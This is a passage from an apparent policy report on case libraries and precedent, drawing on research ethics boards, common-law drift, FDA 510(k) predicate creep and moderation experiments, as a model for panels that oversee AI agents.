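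In the transfusion trial, two committees picked at random would have reached the same final decision only 59% of the time. The committees disagreed mainly about consent, because the researchers planned to enrol babies unless someone opted out. All three committees that refused approval thought this ethically invalid, and two of them thought it wrong for any randomised trial. Whether randomised trials can use opt-out consent is a general question, so a single precedent that bound all 12 committees could have settled it.

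The other two exercises probably exaggerate the disagreement over outcomes, because the committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers. The low percentages in the last column also include trivial points, such as typing errors in the information sheet. Trace and Kolstoe attribute the lowest score to the contentious subject of herbal medicine.

Boards agree much more about easy studies. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a low-risk study in which nurses at 14 American hospitals recorded everyday problems at work. All 14 hospitals obtained approval without revising the protocol, though the boards differed over procedure. Two took the study to a full meeting, and two accepted spoken consent while the rest wanted a signed form. The organisers had given every hospital a model application that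 a board in Texas had already approved, which may have helped.

### What boards remember

One common explanation for the disagreement is that some boards have more staff, time and training than others. The sociologist Laura Stark found another, which is that boards rely on their own past decisions. She observed and recorded the meetings of three boards for a year, and described the results in the National Academies' workshop report *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*. Members compared each protocol with ones their own board had already decided, which Stark calls *local precedents*, and rarely worked from the broad federal rules.

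Local precedents can make each board consistent with its own past decisions even as boards diverge from each other. Suppose one board allowed opt-out consent when the question first came up and another refused it. If each follows its own precedent, they will contradict each other for years while both believe they are being consistent. Stark also gave 18 boards a made-up proposal for a study testing whether companies screen former convicts differently by race. According to Inside Higher Ed, the boards' responses were "very different".

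Three boards are a small sample, but other observations fit. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites a study in which Lidz and colleagues followed 104 protocol reviews. Boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of them, yet half of the reviews omitted the comparison of risks and benefits that federal rules require. Boards evidently had habits that the rules do not explain, though the study does not prove that these came from past cases.

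Local precedents exist mostly in members' memories, so they depend on who is on the board. Stark says that a board whose members rarely change develops fixed habits and looks for a narrow range of problems. A board with high turnover loses track of its past decisions and treats similar protocols differently from one year to the next. Members may also choose a poor comparison when a method is new to them.

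Researchers are often the ones who remember a board's past decisions. Andrew Hedrick, who analyses protocols for Ohio State University's boards, told Relias Media that investigators usually alert the staff when a board demands changes it did not ask of a similar study. Sometimes the board can point to a real difference between the studies, which amounts to distinguishing the precedent. But researchers have no reason to mention cases where a board was stricter with someone else. A company that builds AI agents would have the same incentive to bring up only the decisions in its favour.

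### Sunnybrook's decision bank and two other collections

Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a hospital in Toronto, tried to give its research ethics board a written record to use instead of memory. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* (Bean, Henry and colleagues, 2010) describes the hospital's "decision bank", which stores the board's decisions on particular issues under general themes such as consent, study design and privacy. A member with a question about consent can therefore find an answer from a study of an unrelated disease. The hospital wanted quicker, more consistent and more accountable decisions.

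It is unclear whether Sunnybrook's precedent bank worked. Bean and colleagues described it in its early stages, and no later evaluation seems to have compared decisions made with and without it. According to the National Academies, only people inside the institution could consult the bank. Even if it worked perfectly, it would have made Sunnybrook's local precedents more reliable without bringing them closer to those of other hospitals.

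New Zealand has a public archive, the Ethics Application Repository at the University of Otago. Stark thinks public collections could help researchers as well as boards, because a researcher with an unfamiliar method could show that another board had approved it. Material is hard to get because researchers worry about their intellectual property and hesitate to share protocols for studies still in progress. Protocols from finished studies go out of date sooner.

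The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which deals with the use of medical records in England and Wales, also uses precedent. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* (Schaefer, Laurie and colleagues, 2020) cites it as an example of a body that compiles summaries of its past cases to keep its decisions consistent when its members change. The paper recommends this practice to boards that must decide whether a study serves the "public interest" well enough to use people's data without consent. That phrase has no precise definition, so applicants can learn more from seeing which studies passed.

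Schaefer and colleagues propose that the full board review every such application at first, and perhaps let one or two members decide once there are enough precedents. An AI oversight panel could save staff time the same way. But Schaefer and colleagues give no figures on how consistent the Confidentiality Advisory Group's decisions are, so its example shows little more than that a standing body can adopt the practice.

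### The AEREO pilot

The most careful attempt came from the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), a group of researchers and research-oversight specialists based at the University of Pennsylvania. Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, wanted to know whether anyone could turn a board's old decisions into usable precedents. They took protocols and decisions from comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments with one another, and tried several ways of summarising them. A good method had to meet four criteria:

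- efficiency, so that a summary does not take too long to produce;
- validity, so that it is true to what the board decided;
- searchability;
- comprehensiveness.

None of the methods met all four. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a co-author and AEREO's co-chair, told Relias Media the team had learned that boards need to write the summaries as they review each protocol.

Sparse records help explain why. Rosenfeld, another co-author of the pilot, points out in *Managing What You Can't Measure* (2020) that federal rules require minutes to give reasons only for decisions that members disputed. Many boards record the bare minimum, presumably because they fear liability. Someone who summarises such a decision years later has to leave the reason out, guess it, or reread the whole file.

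Fuller minutes do not necessarily solve the problem. English committees use a minutes template with ten headings, but Trace and Kolstoe still could not tell why similar discussions had ended in different opinions. If a board does not record its reasons, later reviewers cannot tell how it ranked the factors on each side.

Boards approve paradigm cases without comment, so recording reasons only for disputed decisions also leaves out the cases a library needs first. A panel overseeing AI agents would have to write down why it let an agent reset passwords unsupervised, even if no one on the panel thought this worth discussing.

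The AEREO team planned to test real-time summaries next, but five years later there are no results. AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) still listed the "decision summary bank" as in progress in autumn 2026, along with research into what helps or hinders it at individual institutions. AEREO's *Publications and Completed Projects* includes no paper on precedent after the pilot. Writing up reasons during a busy meeting may be hard to arrange, and the delay does not mean that the idea has failed.

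### Has a library made any board more consistent?

AEREO has good reasons to hope that precedents will make boards more predictable, but nobody involved in these projects has reported a measured improvement. Researchers have measured how often boards disagree, and the AEREO team tested ways of summarising decisions.

The closest thing to evidence of improvement comes from Schaefer and colleagues, who write that inconsistency among English committees has fallen over time, partly because the committees learn how their answers compare with those of other committees. This is plausible but hard to establish, because each exercise uses a different study and the later studies may have been less contentious.

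It would be harder still to show that a library made decisions *better*. Rosenfeld notes that no system records how often research harms participants. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that federal agencies look for ways to measure how well boards protect people, according to a meeting summary from HHS, the US health department. Until someone can measure this, a library could lead boards to agree on a bad rule without anyone noticing. Outcomes are easier to measure in AI oversight, at least for actions like deleting records, because a company can log what the agent did and whether anyone later had to repair the damage.

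### A taxonomy as a finding aid

A board that records its reasons still needs a way to find the relevant past cases. Sunnybrook sorted its decisions by ethical issue. Rosenfeld would sort whole protocols by treatment, target condition, level of risk and trial phase, so that members can quickly see the most similar studies. Both are classification schemes, so a case library still needs the kind of taxonomy it was supposed to replace.

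However, a taxonomy has to meet fewer requirements when it is used only as an index. If Waghmare and Sufi's classes are used to assign duties, a reviewer who wrongly labels a deletion "restorable" lets the agent go ahead without asking. If the same classes only help people search, the reviewer may miss a useful precedent but still has to think about the case. An index can also file one case under several headings, such as "restorable" and "affects another company", while a scheme that assigns duties needs a rule for which heading takes priority.

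Mistakes in filing still matter, because a reviewer who misses a precedent may contradict it. Trace and Kolstoe found that the minutes of English ethics boards seldom put points under the most suitable heading. Some minutes recorded no issues in an area, then listed that area among the reasons for the decision. *Chat-IRB?* proposes using language models to search a board's own records and check new decisions for consistency. This could make the headings less important, but it could not recover reasons that nobody wrote down.

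### Why boards keep their decisions to themselves

Published decisions can reveal sensitive information. *Ethics Outside the Box* considers three remedies: removing the sensitive details, waiting until the study is over, or publishing only successful applications. Publishing only successful applications would badly distort a case library, because reviewers would find no reasons for refusing a study. Schaefer and colleagues suggest publishing brief reasons for whole classes of research, without details of the researchers. This is safer, but it leaves out many of the facts people need to compare cases. A library of AI oversight cases would face the same trade-off over trade secrets, customers' data and security weaknesses.

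Boards are also reluctant to rely on each other's decisions. In the study of nurses, the organisers strongly encouraged all 14 hospitals to accept the Texas board's approval, and only one did. For *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015) sent one protocol to 19 boards and another to 16, nearly all in Germany, after the coordinating site's board had approved both. Two boards in each group accepted the earlier decision without doing their own review. None of the others objected to either study, but some took as long as four months to decide.

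One reason is that a hospital remains legally responsible for its own research. When an American network of about 25 medical centres set up a central board, it needed 57 separate agreements, and some people still wanted their own board to approve the first protocol. Accepting another board's decision is a bigger step than consulting it for guidance, but a company that would be liable for an agent's mistakes may be just as unwilling to follow a precedent set by a competitor's reviewers.

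Even a library that stays inside one institution needs funding, server space and staff time, according to Stark. The work continues after the cases are added, because old decisions stop being safe to follow. In Hedrick's example, an online survey asks hospital patients for their age, gender, ethnicity and number of children. A board might reasonably call the answers anonymous, but adding a postcode could identify many respondents. At Ohio State, a policy committee decides how the university's boards should handle such questions when it notices widespread inconsistency. Without such a committee, people searching a library would keep finding the old answer.

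## Do standards drift when each decision is justified by an earlier one?

A board that follows its own precedents can make each decision consistent with the last and still drift far from its original standards without anyone intending it.

Suppose reviewers have let an AI agent delete 500 duplicate records without a person's approval, and they treat any request within 5% of the last one allowed as similar enough to allow too. The next agent may then delete 525 records, and the one after that 551.

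| Further approvals | Largest deletion allowed | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 525 | 5% |
| 5 | 638 | 28% |
| 10 | 814 | 63% |
| 14 | 990 | 98% |
| 29 | 2,058 | 312% |

If each approval raises a 500-record limit by 5%, fourteen approvals nearly double it to 990 (500 × 1.05<sup>14</sup>), although the largest single increase is only 47 records. The limit rises this far because every request is for an increase and each reviewer compares the new request with the latest approval. If every reviewer instead allowed at most 5% above the original 500, the limit would never pass 525.

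Reviewers can follow precedent without letting standards drift. On a strict reading, a decision to allow 500 deletions covers only 500 or fewer, because the case for letting the agent act alone is weaker for a larger deletion. Drift starts when reviewers treat a case that is merely similar to an earlier one as if it were the same.

Drift can also produce a sensible standard. If agents have become more reliable, 990 may be a better limit than 500, but nobody who made the decisions in the chain considered whether it was.

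### Other ways a standard can move

Small extensions are the most familiar cause of drift, but the order of the cases matters too. Two oversight panels could diverge even if both eventually see the same 50 requests, as research ethics boards do when each follows its own local precedents. If one panel's first case is an agent that removes obvious duplicates and the other's is an agent that has wiped a client's accounts, the first panel will compare an ordinary request with a harmless case and the second will compare it with a disaster.

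Companies can shift a standard by choosing which cases to bring, even if the panel has no bias. Suppose half of a panel's mistakes are too lenient and half too strict. Companies will ask the panel to reconsider the strict ones and cite the lenient ones in later requests, as researchers do with ethics boards, so the lenient mistakes remain and lead to more like them.

A decision can also stop being a good precedent when the facts behind it change. Reviewers may have let an agent delete records on its own because the company backed them up every night. If the backups stop, anyone who follows that precedent is allowing something the original reviewers would probably have refused.

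### Does the common law settle down?

Some theorists expect case-by-case decisions to correct themselves. The legal scholar Richard Posner, later a federal judge, suggested in the 1970s that common-law rules tend towards economic efficiency. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, reached a more guarded conclusion from a mathematical model in which appeal judges have policy preferences and can distinguish precedents, though doing so takes effort. Biased judges distort the law, but over time their different biases offset one another, and the distinctions they draw make the law more precise. Legal change is beneficial on average, even when judges have personal agendas. The two economists call this the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo. However, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005) had already found that the law converges on efficient rules only under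 very special circumstances.

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) then tested the idea of convergence on 461 real decisions, made by US state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005. All of them concerned the economic loss rule in construction disputes. This rule stops people from suing in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) for a purely financial loss. If a builder fits windows badly and rain comes in, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort for any furniture the water ruins.

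Niblett and colleagues recorded whether the court in each decision applied the rule or made an exception. Courts in most states accept certain exceptions, such as fraud. Other exceptions were "idiosyncratic", meaning some courts adopted them and others rejected them. Every decision that relied on an idiosyncratic exception had a factually similar case in which a court had applied the rule.

This gave two tests of convergence. If courts were moving towards a strict rule, exceptions of every kind should have become rarer, but if they were moving towards the rule with its accepted exceptions, only the idiosyncratic ones needed to become rarer.

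Both kinds became rarer for about two decades. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to roughly 10% of cases by the mid-1990s but then rose again, although nothing in the construction industry explained the change. Niblett and colleagues remark that they would have concluded that the law had converged if they had written ten years earlier.

Plaintiffs' choices about which claims to bring explain part of the reversal. As courts became stricter, plaintiffs made fewer claims of negligence and more claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation, which the rule was less likely to block. But this explains only the accepted exceptions. Idiosyncratic exceptions increased because courts adopted exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected. According to Niblett and colleagues, the law failed to converge mainly because courts distinguished earlier cases in ways other courts would not accept.

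That fits poorly with the Cardozo theorem, in which distinguishing helps because it brings new information into the law. An exception that several courts have already considered and rejected adds little new information. The theorem could still be true, because it concerns the average quality of the law and the data show only whether courts came to agree.

The rise in idiosyncratic exceptions also rests on only 57 decisions over the whole period, and the upward trend after 1995 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trend becomes significant when the count includes decisions in which a court accepted such an exception but found that the facts did not fit it. Over the full 35 years, courts kept to the rule and its accepted exceptions about 88% of the time.

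The differences between states are larger. Courts in New York made exceptions in 16% of cases and courts in California in 53%. The rate was falling in California and rising in Florida. State courts do not bind one another, so the law could be settled within a state and still vary across the country. Similarly, standards could be settled within a case library run by a single panel and still vary between libraries run by separate companies.

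In states with more than ten decisions, the first ten were significantly more likely than later ones to use idiosyncratic exceptions. Inexperienced reviewers starting a case library may therefore make their oddest decisions first, when later reviewers have no others to follow.

### From a hip implant to its 95 ancestors

American regulation of medical devices relies even more on comparison with earlier decisions. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer may sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The law requires both devices to have the same intended use, and either the same technological characteristics or differences that do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness (Kim, 2026, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*). Once cleared, the new device can itself serve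 as a predicate for other manufacturers' devices, and critics call the resulting drift "predicate creep".

The best-known example is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices. Kim adds that the implant had six immediate predicates, none of which combined all its functions. Each comparison could look reasonable for one part of the implant while nobody tested the new combination. The 2013 paper also points out that the FDA never assessed many 510(k) predicates for safety and effectiveness, and that some are no longer in use because they did badly in patients.

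The implant also benefited from a decades-old temporary arrangement that let some of the highest-risk devices go through an easier review. Congress intended these devices to face a more demanding review, and in 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the change for those still on the easier route. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA had not finished by December 2012.

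Long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. An FDA reviewer reading a single application would have seen only the predicates it cited.

### What happened with medical AI

Nearly all medical AI products in the United States now take the same route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) went through 510(k). A product with no predicate can use a separate review called De Novo, which creates a new category that later products can join. In 2018 the FDA granted De Novo authorisation to software that alerts stroke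 teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain. By June 2026 it had cleared another 85 products in the same category. The conditions it set for the first product may therefore have shaped the evidence it expected from all the others.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced by hand the ancestry of 98 AI products that help doctors read medical images. The 25 that help with diagnosis all descend from two parents, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. The fracture line changed direction almost at once:

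- The FDA classified the parent, OsteoDetect, as a device for suspected fractures.
- Transpara, which detects breast lesions, claimed equivalence to OsteoDetect.
- Makers of later breast products claimed equivalence to Transpara, and its descendants also include a prostate cancer detector.

Only four of the later products in this line still detected fractures. Another detected collapsed lungs, and its predicate was a fracture detector. In the breast line, a product for heart disease was claimed to be equivalent to one for breast lesions, and both used ultrasound.

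The amount of drift researchers find depends on how broadly they define a product's function. Youssef and colleagues report no mismatches among 67 products that help doctors decide which scans to read first, although their common parent examines the brain and fewer than half of them do. They seem to have treated prioritising scans as the function, whatever the disease. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which covers intensive care products, lists one of these prioritising tools, BriefCase, among three products that differ more substantially from their predicates. Most of the 24 cleared products in that study had only small changes, such as a new algorithm or an extra data source.

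More than a third of the AI products cleared between 2019 and 2021 originated from products without AI, according to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter and colleagues, 2023). Of the 141 predicates manufacturers cited in 2024, 50 were not AI-based, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025).

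### Did patients suffer, and would AI oversight go the same way?

It is hard to say whether this drift has harmed anyone. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study behind these figures, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found that most of the recalled products lacked clinical validation. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) also found more recalls among products with no information about supporting clinical studies. Both results point to missing tests, which is a different problem from a long chain of predicates, though a manufacturer may skip the tests because its device is easy to compare with a predicate.

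There is better evidence that faults pass from predicate devices to the devices cleared by comparison with them. *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls* (McCarty, 2023) reports on a study of 510(k) devices in general, which found that devices whose predicate had been recalled at least three times were more likely than average to be recalled themselves. But some types of device may be riskier than others, which would produce the same pattern.

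Recalls also miss products that work as designed but don't help patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers had tested only three of 1,357 AI devices for improvements in patients' health before the devices reached the market.

The FDA decides whether a product may be sold, not how closely people must watch it in use, so these findings apply to AI oversight only by analogy. The analogy is closest where the applicant chooses what its product is compared with. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes choosing a predicate as an important first step for the manufacturer, because the predicate determines the product's class and the information needed to show equivalence. A company that could pick the precedent for its own AI agent could likewise choose a lenient one.

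In other ways 510(k) is a poor model of a case library. It tests whether a device resembles a predicate, whereas a worked case includes the reason for the decision. If reviewers had recorded that they let an agent delete 500 records because staff could check that many in an afternoon, that reason would not justify a request for 990. The FDA can also ask for new evidence, and Alshahrani cites a study that found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 AI devices. The 510(k) record therefore shows how far decisions can drift when nobody has to compare them with the original, but not that they would drift as far in a library with written reasons.

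### Do taxonomies drift as well?

The FDA's categories have shifted too. Congress defined "medical device" in 1976, when the term meant physical objects, and Kim notes that the definition has hardly changed since. In the late 1980s the FDA decided that some standalone software counted as a device, and it later classified machine-learning models as a kind of software. Vincent Brannigan, a professor of consumer economics, complained to a congressional hearing in 1986 that the FDA's approach to software was "to treat it the same as all the other things".

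Individual categories have broadened in the same way. In Kim's example, medical image analysis software that uses deep learning to outline parts of the body has the same risk class as software that lets the user adjust the brightness. Terms in the legal test broadened too. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how the lack of a clear official definition of "intended use" allowed permissive and inconsistent readings, until the FDA was clearing significantly altered devices as equivalent to established ones.

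Changes made by amending a list are easier to trace. The EU changed the AI Act's definition of "safety component" in a published law with a date and reasons. That change was deliberate, so it was not drift, but many small amendments could add up to drift if nobody reviewed their combined effect.

When reviewers reinterpret a category, its written definition stays the same. To find out whether they now read "restorable" more generously than they did three years ago, someone would need a record of the actions they had put in that class. For this reason, drift through a chain of precedents is often easier to detect. Youssef and colleagues could trace a series of device clearances from fractures to prostate cancer because each clearance named its predicate. But they could recognise the change as drift because the FDA had also written down what the first product was for. A category definition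 provides the same kind of fixed point.

Missing records limit how far back these decisions can be traced. The mesh researchers found no information about predicates in 128 instances, and Kim could trace the ancestry of one AI tool for breast imaging back only to 1991, because the FDA had not kept earlier records for it.

### Remedies

Overruling the latest precedent undoes only one step. If a panel overruled the fourteenth approval in the deletion example, the limit would fall from 990 to 943. To undo the rest of the drift, the panel would have to find the decision where the chain went wrong and re-examine every later decision that relied on it. Each record therefore needs to list the precedents its reviewers used. Otherwise reviewers keep relying on bad precedents. By one estimate in the predicate creep study, about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that has been recalled.

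Frequent overruling can also make standards unstable. Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Overruling and the Instability of Law* models courts that overrule precedents instead of distinguishing them, and finds that the law swings back and forth when judges are polarised. If a panel's members disagreed sharply about AI risk, the standards in its case library could swing in the same way each time the membership changed.

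Another option is periodic restatement, in which experts review the decisions on a subject and write out the rule in one place. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has done this for the economic loss rule. Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* explains that the rule's boundaries had varied from state to state, which often puzzled lawyers. A restatement does not bind courts, and advice from a respected source can lose its influence. In 1986 the US Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in a shipping case that did not bind state courts. Niblett and colleagues found no effect on how quickly state courts converged, and those courts cited the decision less often after the early 1990s.

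A panel in charge of a library could make its restatement binding, but a faithful summary of the deletion cases would put the limit at 990 and so endorse the drift. The panel should instead decide what the limit ought to be, then check which past decisions fit it.

Expiry dates address decisions whose underlying facts are out of date. In 2018 the FDA announced plans to publish a list of devices based on predicates more than ten years old. Kim objects that a list would not stop anyone from using an old predicate, and that devices with newer predicates are not necessarily safer. An age limit would also catch few AI products. Almarie and colleagues found that the median predicate cited in 2024 was only 2.2 years old, and a series of devices can drift far from the original even if each one cites a predicate that recent.

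Automatic expiry could make drift worse. In the deletion example, the original approval to delete 500 records would expire first, leaving reviewers with only the more generous decisions for comparison. It would be better to tie expiry to the facts behind each decision. A decision that relied on nightly backups could lapse when the backups stop, while an old case would stay in the library if a reviewer confirmed that its facts still held.

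The most direct protection against small extensions is to compare each request with the original paradigm case as well as with the nearest precedent. Suppose reviewers must ask the panel before going more than 10% above the original limit. They could approve the first request, for 525 records, but would have to send the second, for 551, to the panel. The panel could still raise the limit to 990, but it would have to choose that number and defend it. Similarly, FDA reviewers who had to compare a prostate cancer detector with the original fracture detector would have to explain why the comparison was fair.

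Many differences between cases are not expressed as percentages, so reviewers would often have to ask whether the reason for the paradigm still applies. If the paradigm was a mistake or technology has made it outdated, the panel should replace it openly.

A panel that compares each case with a paradigm still sees only the cases that companies choose to bring. To find others, it could take a random sample of actions from the agents' logs, including ones no person reviewed, and decide whether each should have needed approval. If it often required approval where the existing precedents did not, that would suggest the library had grown too lenient, or that companies had been selective about which questions they asked.

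## Do people and AI models decide more accurately from past cases than from written rules?

In *Case Law Grounding* (released in 2023, published in 2025), University of Washington computer scientists Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang had people and a language model judge social media posts using either a list of written rules or similar posts that a community had already judged. The studies of hospital ethicists and research ethics boards did not compare reviewers who had past cases with reviewers who had only rules.

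### How the experiment worked

The case method has three steps:

1. *Retrieve.* Software turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 15 past posts closest to the new one.
2. *Select.* The decision-maker marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applying, without having to give a reason.
3. *Derive.* A formula takes the most common decision among the selected precedents. The closest precedent breaks a tie.

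Suppose a participant judging a comment that advertises a chat server selects four past comments as precedents. If moderators removed three of them and kept one, the formula returns "remove", whatever the participant thinks of the new comment.

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. In the first, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from communities they belonged to: Games, Coronavirus, or AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts. In the second, 60 people from the survey platform Prolific rated how toxic posts were, from 1 to 5. All 60 had seen toxic posts online, and Chen and Zhang grouped them by whether they had also been the target of one. The written rules were each community's published guidelines in the first task and a list of signs of toxicity in the second.

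The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each method was than written rules.

| Group | People, formula decides | People, free to decide after seeing the cases | Language model, formula decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never targeted | +16.7 | Not significant | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, targeted | +19.1 | Not significant | +20.8 |
| Coronavirus | +23.3 | Not significant | +23.9 |
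| Games | +16.0 | Not significant | +32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 | +10.6 (not significant) |

Fifteen cases may be more than reviewers need. When Chen and Zhang simulated shorter lists, accuracy levelled off at three cases in one toxicity group and at five in Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten in Games. Very short lists gave erratic results because sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right answer.

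### Does a precedent have to bind?

The middle column is the most relevant to oversight standards because many already include examples. After selecting precedents, participants also gave their own answers, which could differ from the formula's. In four groups, these answers were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had only the rules. If that holds generally, adding examples to a standard may achieve little unless reviewers have to follow them.

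The pattern was reversed for AmItheAsshole, where free answers beat the rules by 20 points and the formula made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators were lenient about ambiguous comments, so precedents had less to clarify. This could explain why the formula helped so little, but not why people did well when they were free to ignore it.

The evidence for binding is weaker than it appears in the table. There may be a real benefit even where a result is not significant, and Chen and Zhang report no direct test of the formula against the free answers. The samples were also small. Each participant judged ten comments, and the Coronavirus result comes from a single set of ten.

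"Binding" also had an unusual meaning in this experiment. A judge who follows a binding precedent accepts a duty to do so, but here the formula made the decisions, so nobody had to make one they disagreed with. The results suggest that people were better at recognising similar cases than at drawing a conclusion from them. However, reviewers who knew that their selection would determine the decision might choose precedents to get the answer they wanted.

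### What counted as the right answer

For the Reddit comments, an answer counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done. For toxicity, it had to match the average rating from earlier raters with similar experience of toxic posts. The precedents came from the same records as the correct answers. If moderators regularly removed jokes that their guidelines allowed, participants would score higher by copying the moderators than by applying the guidelines faithfully.

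The experiment therefore shows that past decisions can convey a community's practice better than its published rules. It is good evidence about consistency, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

### Do newer models still do better with cases?

The language model in the experiment was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old. Chen and Zhang could not test free-form answers with it because the precedents would not all fit into one prompt. Several 2026 studies make similar comparisons with newer models, but none repeats the part with people.

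*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that choose from a list of answers instead of writing text. For each post, the models had to pick the rule it broke or answer that it broke none. They received the full list of rules, either alone or with the five most similar past decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

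| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Wider range of Reddit communities | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Cases helped Jev every time but made Laya slightly worse in the first test. Even Jev's results on the wider Reddit test were poor, since half the comments broke no rule and always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%.

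Jev scored higher on both Reddit tests (72.5% and 58.3%) with cases but no written rules. The comparison is unfair because Jev then only had to choose among the rules that appeared in the retrieved cases. In the wider test, it identified the broken rule in only 26.5% of violations, compared with 43.9% when it had both rules and cases. It scored well mainly by letting more comments through.

On the Facebook test, Mazzoni and Failla also replaced the names of the policy categories in the past cases with meaningless codes. Jev scored slightly higher with the codes (52.5%) than with the names (50.9%). It apparently matched the new post to similar old ones without relying on what the categories meant. Mazzoni and Failla warn that a model working from precedents may reproduce past inconsistency and bias.

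Staff at the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu went further and used a vote among past cases to make the decision. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 40,000 posts that moderators had sorted into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. For each new post, the system finds the 16 closest cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own risk level. If none is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

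Averaged over the four levels, about 84% of the system's assignments of posts to a level were correct. The figure was about 65% for a language model given cases from the same library as examples, and about 50% for a model given only the written policy. Chen and Zhang found the same order in most of their groups, with binding cases first.

However, the voting system also had the advantage of a separate model, which Lu and colleagues had trained on 100,000 posts to pick out the phrases and claims that mattered before the system looked for similar cases. In a simpler test with only "safe" and "unsafe" posts, voting was right about 86% of the time with this model and about 67% of the time on the raw posts. Much of the gain therefore came from knowing which facts to compare, the part of casuistry that Jonsen called morphology.

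### When written rules do just as well

The most direct recent test of rules against examples found almost no difference in accuracy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They gave models either Bluesky's written policy (about 3,000 words) or ten examples of past moderation for each type of violation and ten safe posts.

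They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were unsafe with the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged, and has a maximum of 1. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of those posts were unsafe, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. Running the models with examples cost more than running them with the written policy: 2.7 times as much for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6.

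Cases clearly beat written rules in the other studies but not here, and one likely reason is who had decided the cases. In *Case Law Grounding* and at Xiaohongshu, the past cases and the correct answers came from the same source, so the cases contained information about how those people judged. Majumdar and colleagues took their examples from Bluesky's moderation service but wrote the correct answers themselves by applying Bluesky's written categories. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated, they judged about 16% to be safe. Gemini 3.5 may also be better at following a long policy than the smaller open model that Lu and colleagues tested with written rules.

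If this explanation is right, a case library is most useful for teaching new reviewers to decide as an existing panel does. A company that borrows another company's library would also adopt the habits of the other company's reviewers, and its decisions might become less accurate by its own standards.

The choice of examples also made a large difference. Models did best with typical examples of each violation, much like a casuist's paradigm cases. They did much worse with the past cases most similar to the new post, and flagged too many posts. Those cases were all posts that Bluesky had moderated as violations, so the models had no similar but acceptable posts for comparison. A library that recorded only the occasions when an AI agent needed approval would probably make reviewers overcautious in the same way.

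AI developers have a similar choice when they teach a model which requests to refuse. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed safety rules with short, general rules plus illustrative cases. Small open models trained with the short rules and cases gave safer answers and lost less helpfulness on harmless requests. The cases were not binding, so examples can evidently help without a formula to enforce them. But the rules were also shorter, which may explain some of the improvement.

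### Filling a library before there are real cases

Xiaohongshu's 40,000 cases are far more than any oversight panel could expect to have. Even NSPE's long-running engineering ethics board has published only a small fraction of that number. In *Case Repositories*, Kevin Feng and colleagues propose a faster way to build a collection and try parts of it on how an AI system should respond to requests for legal advice.

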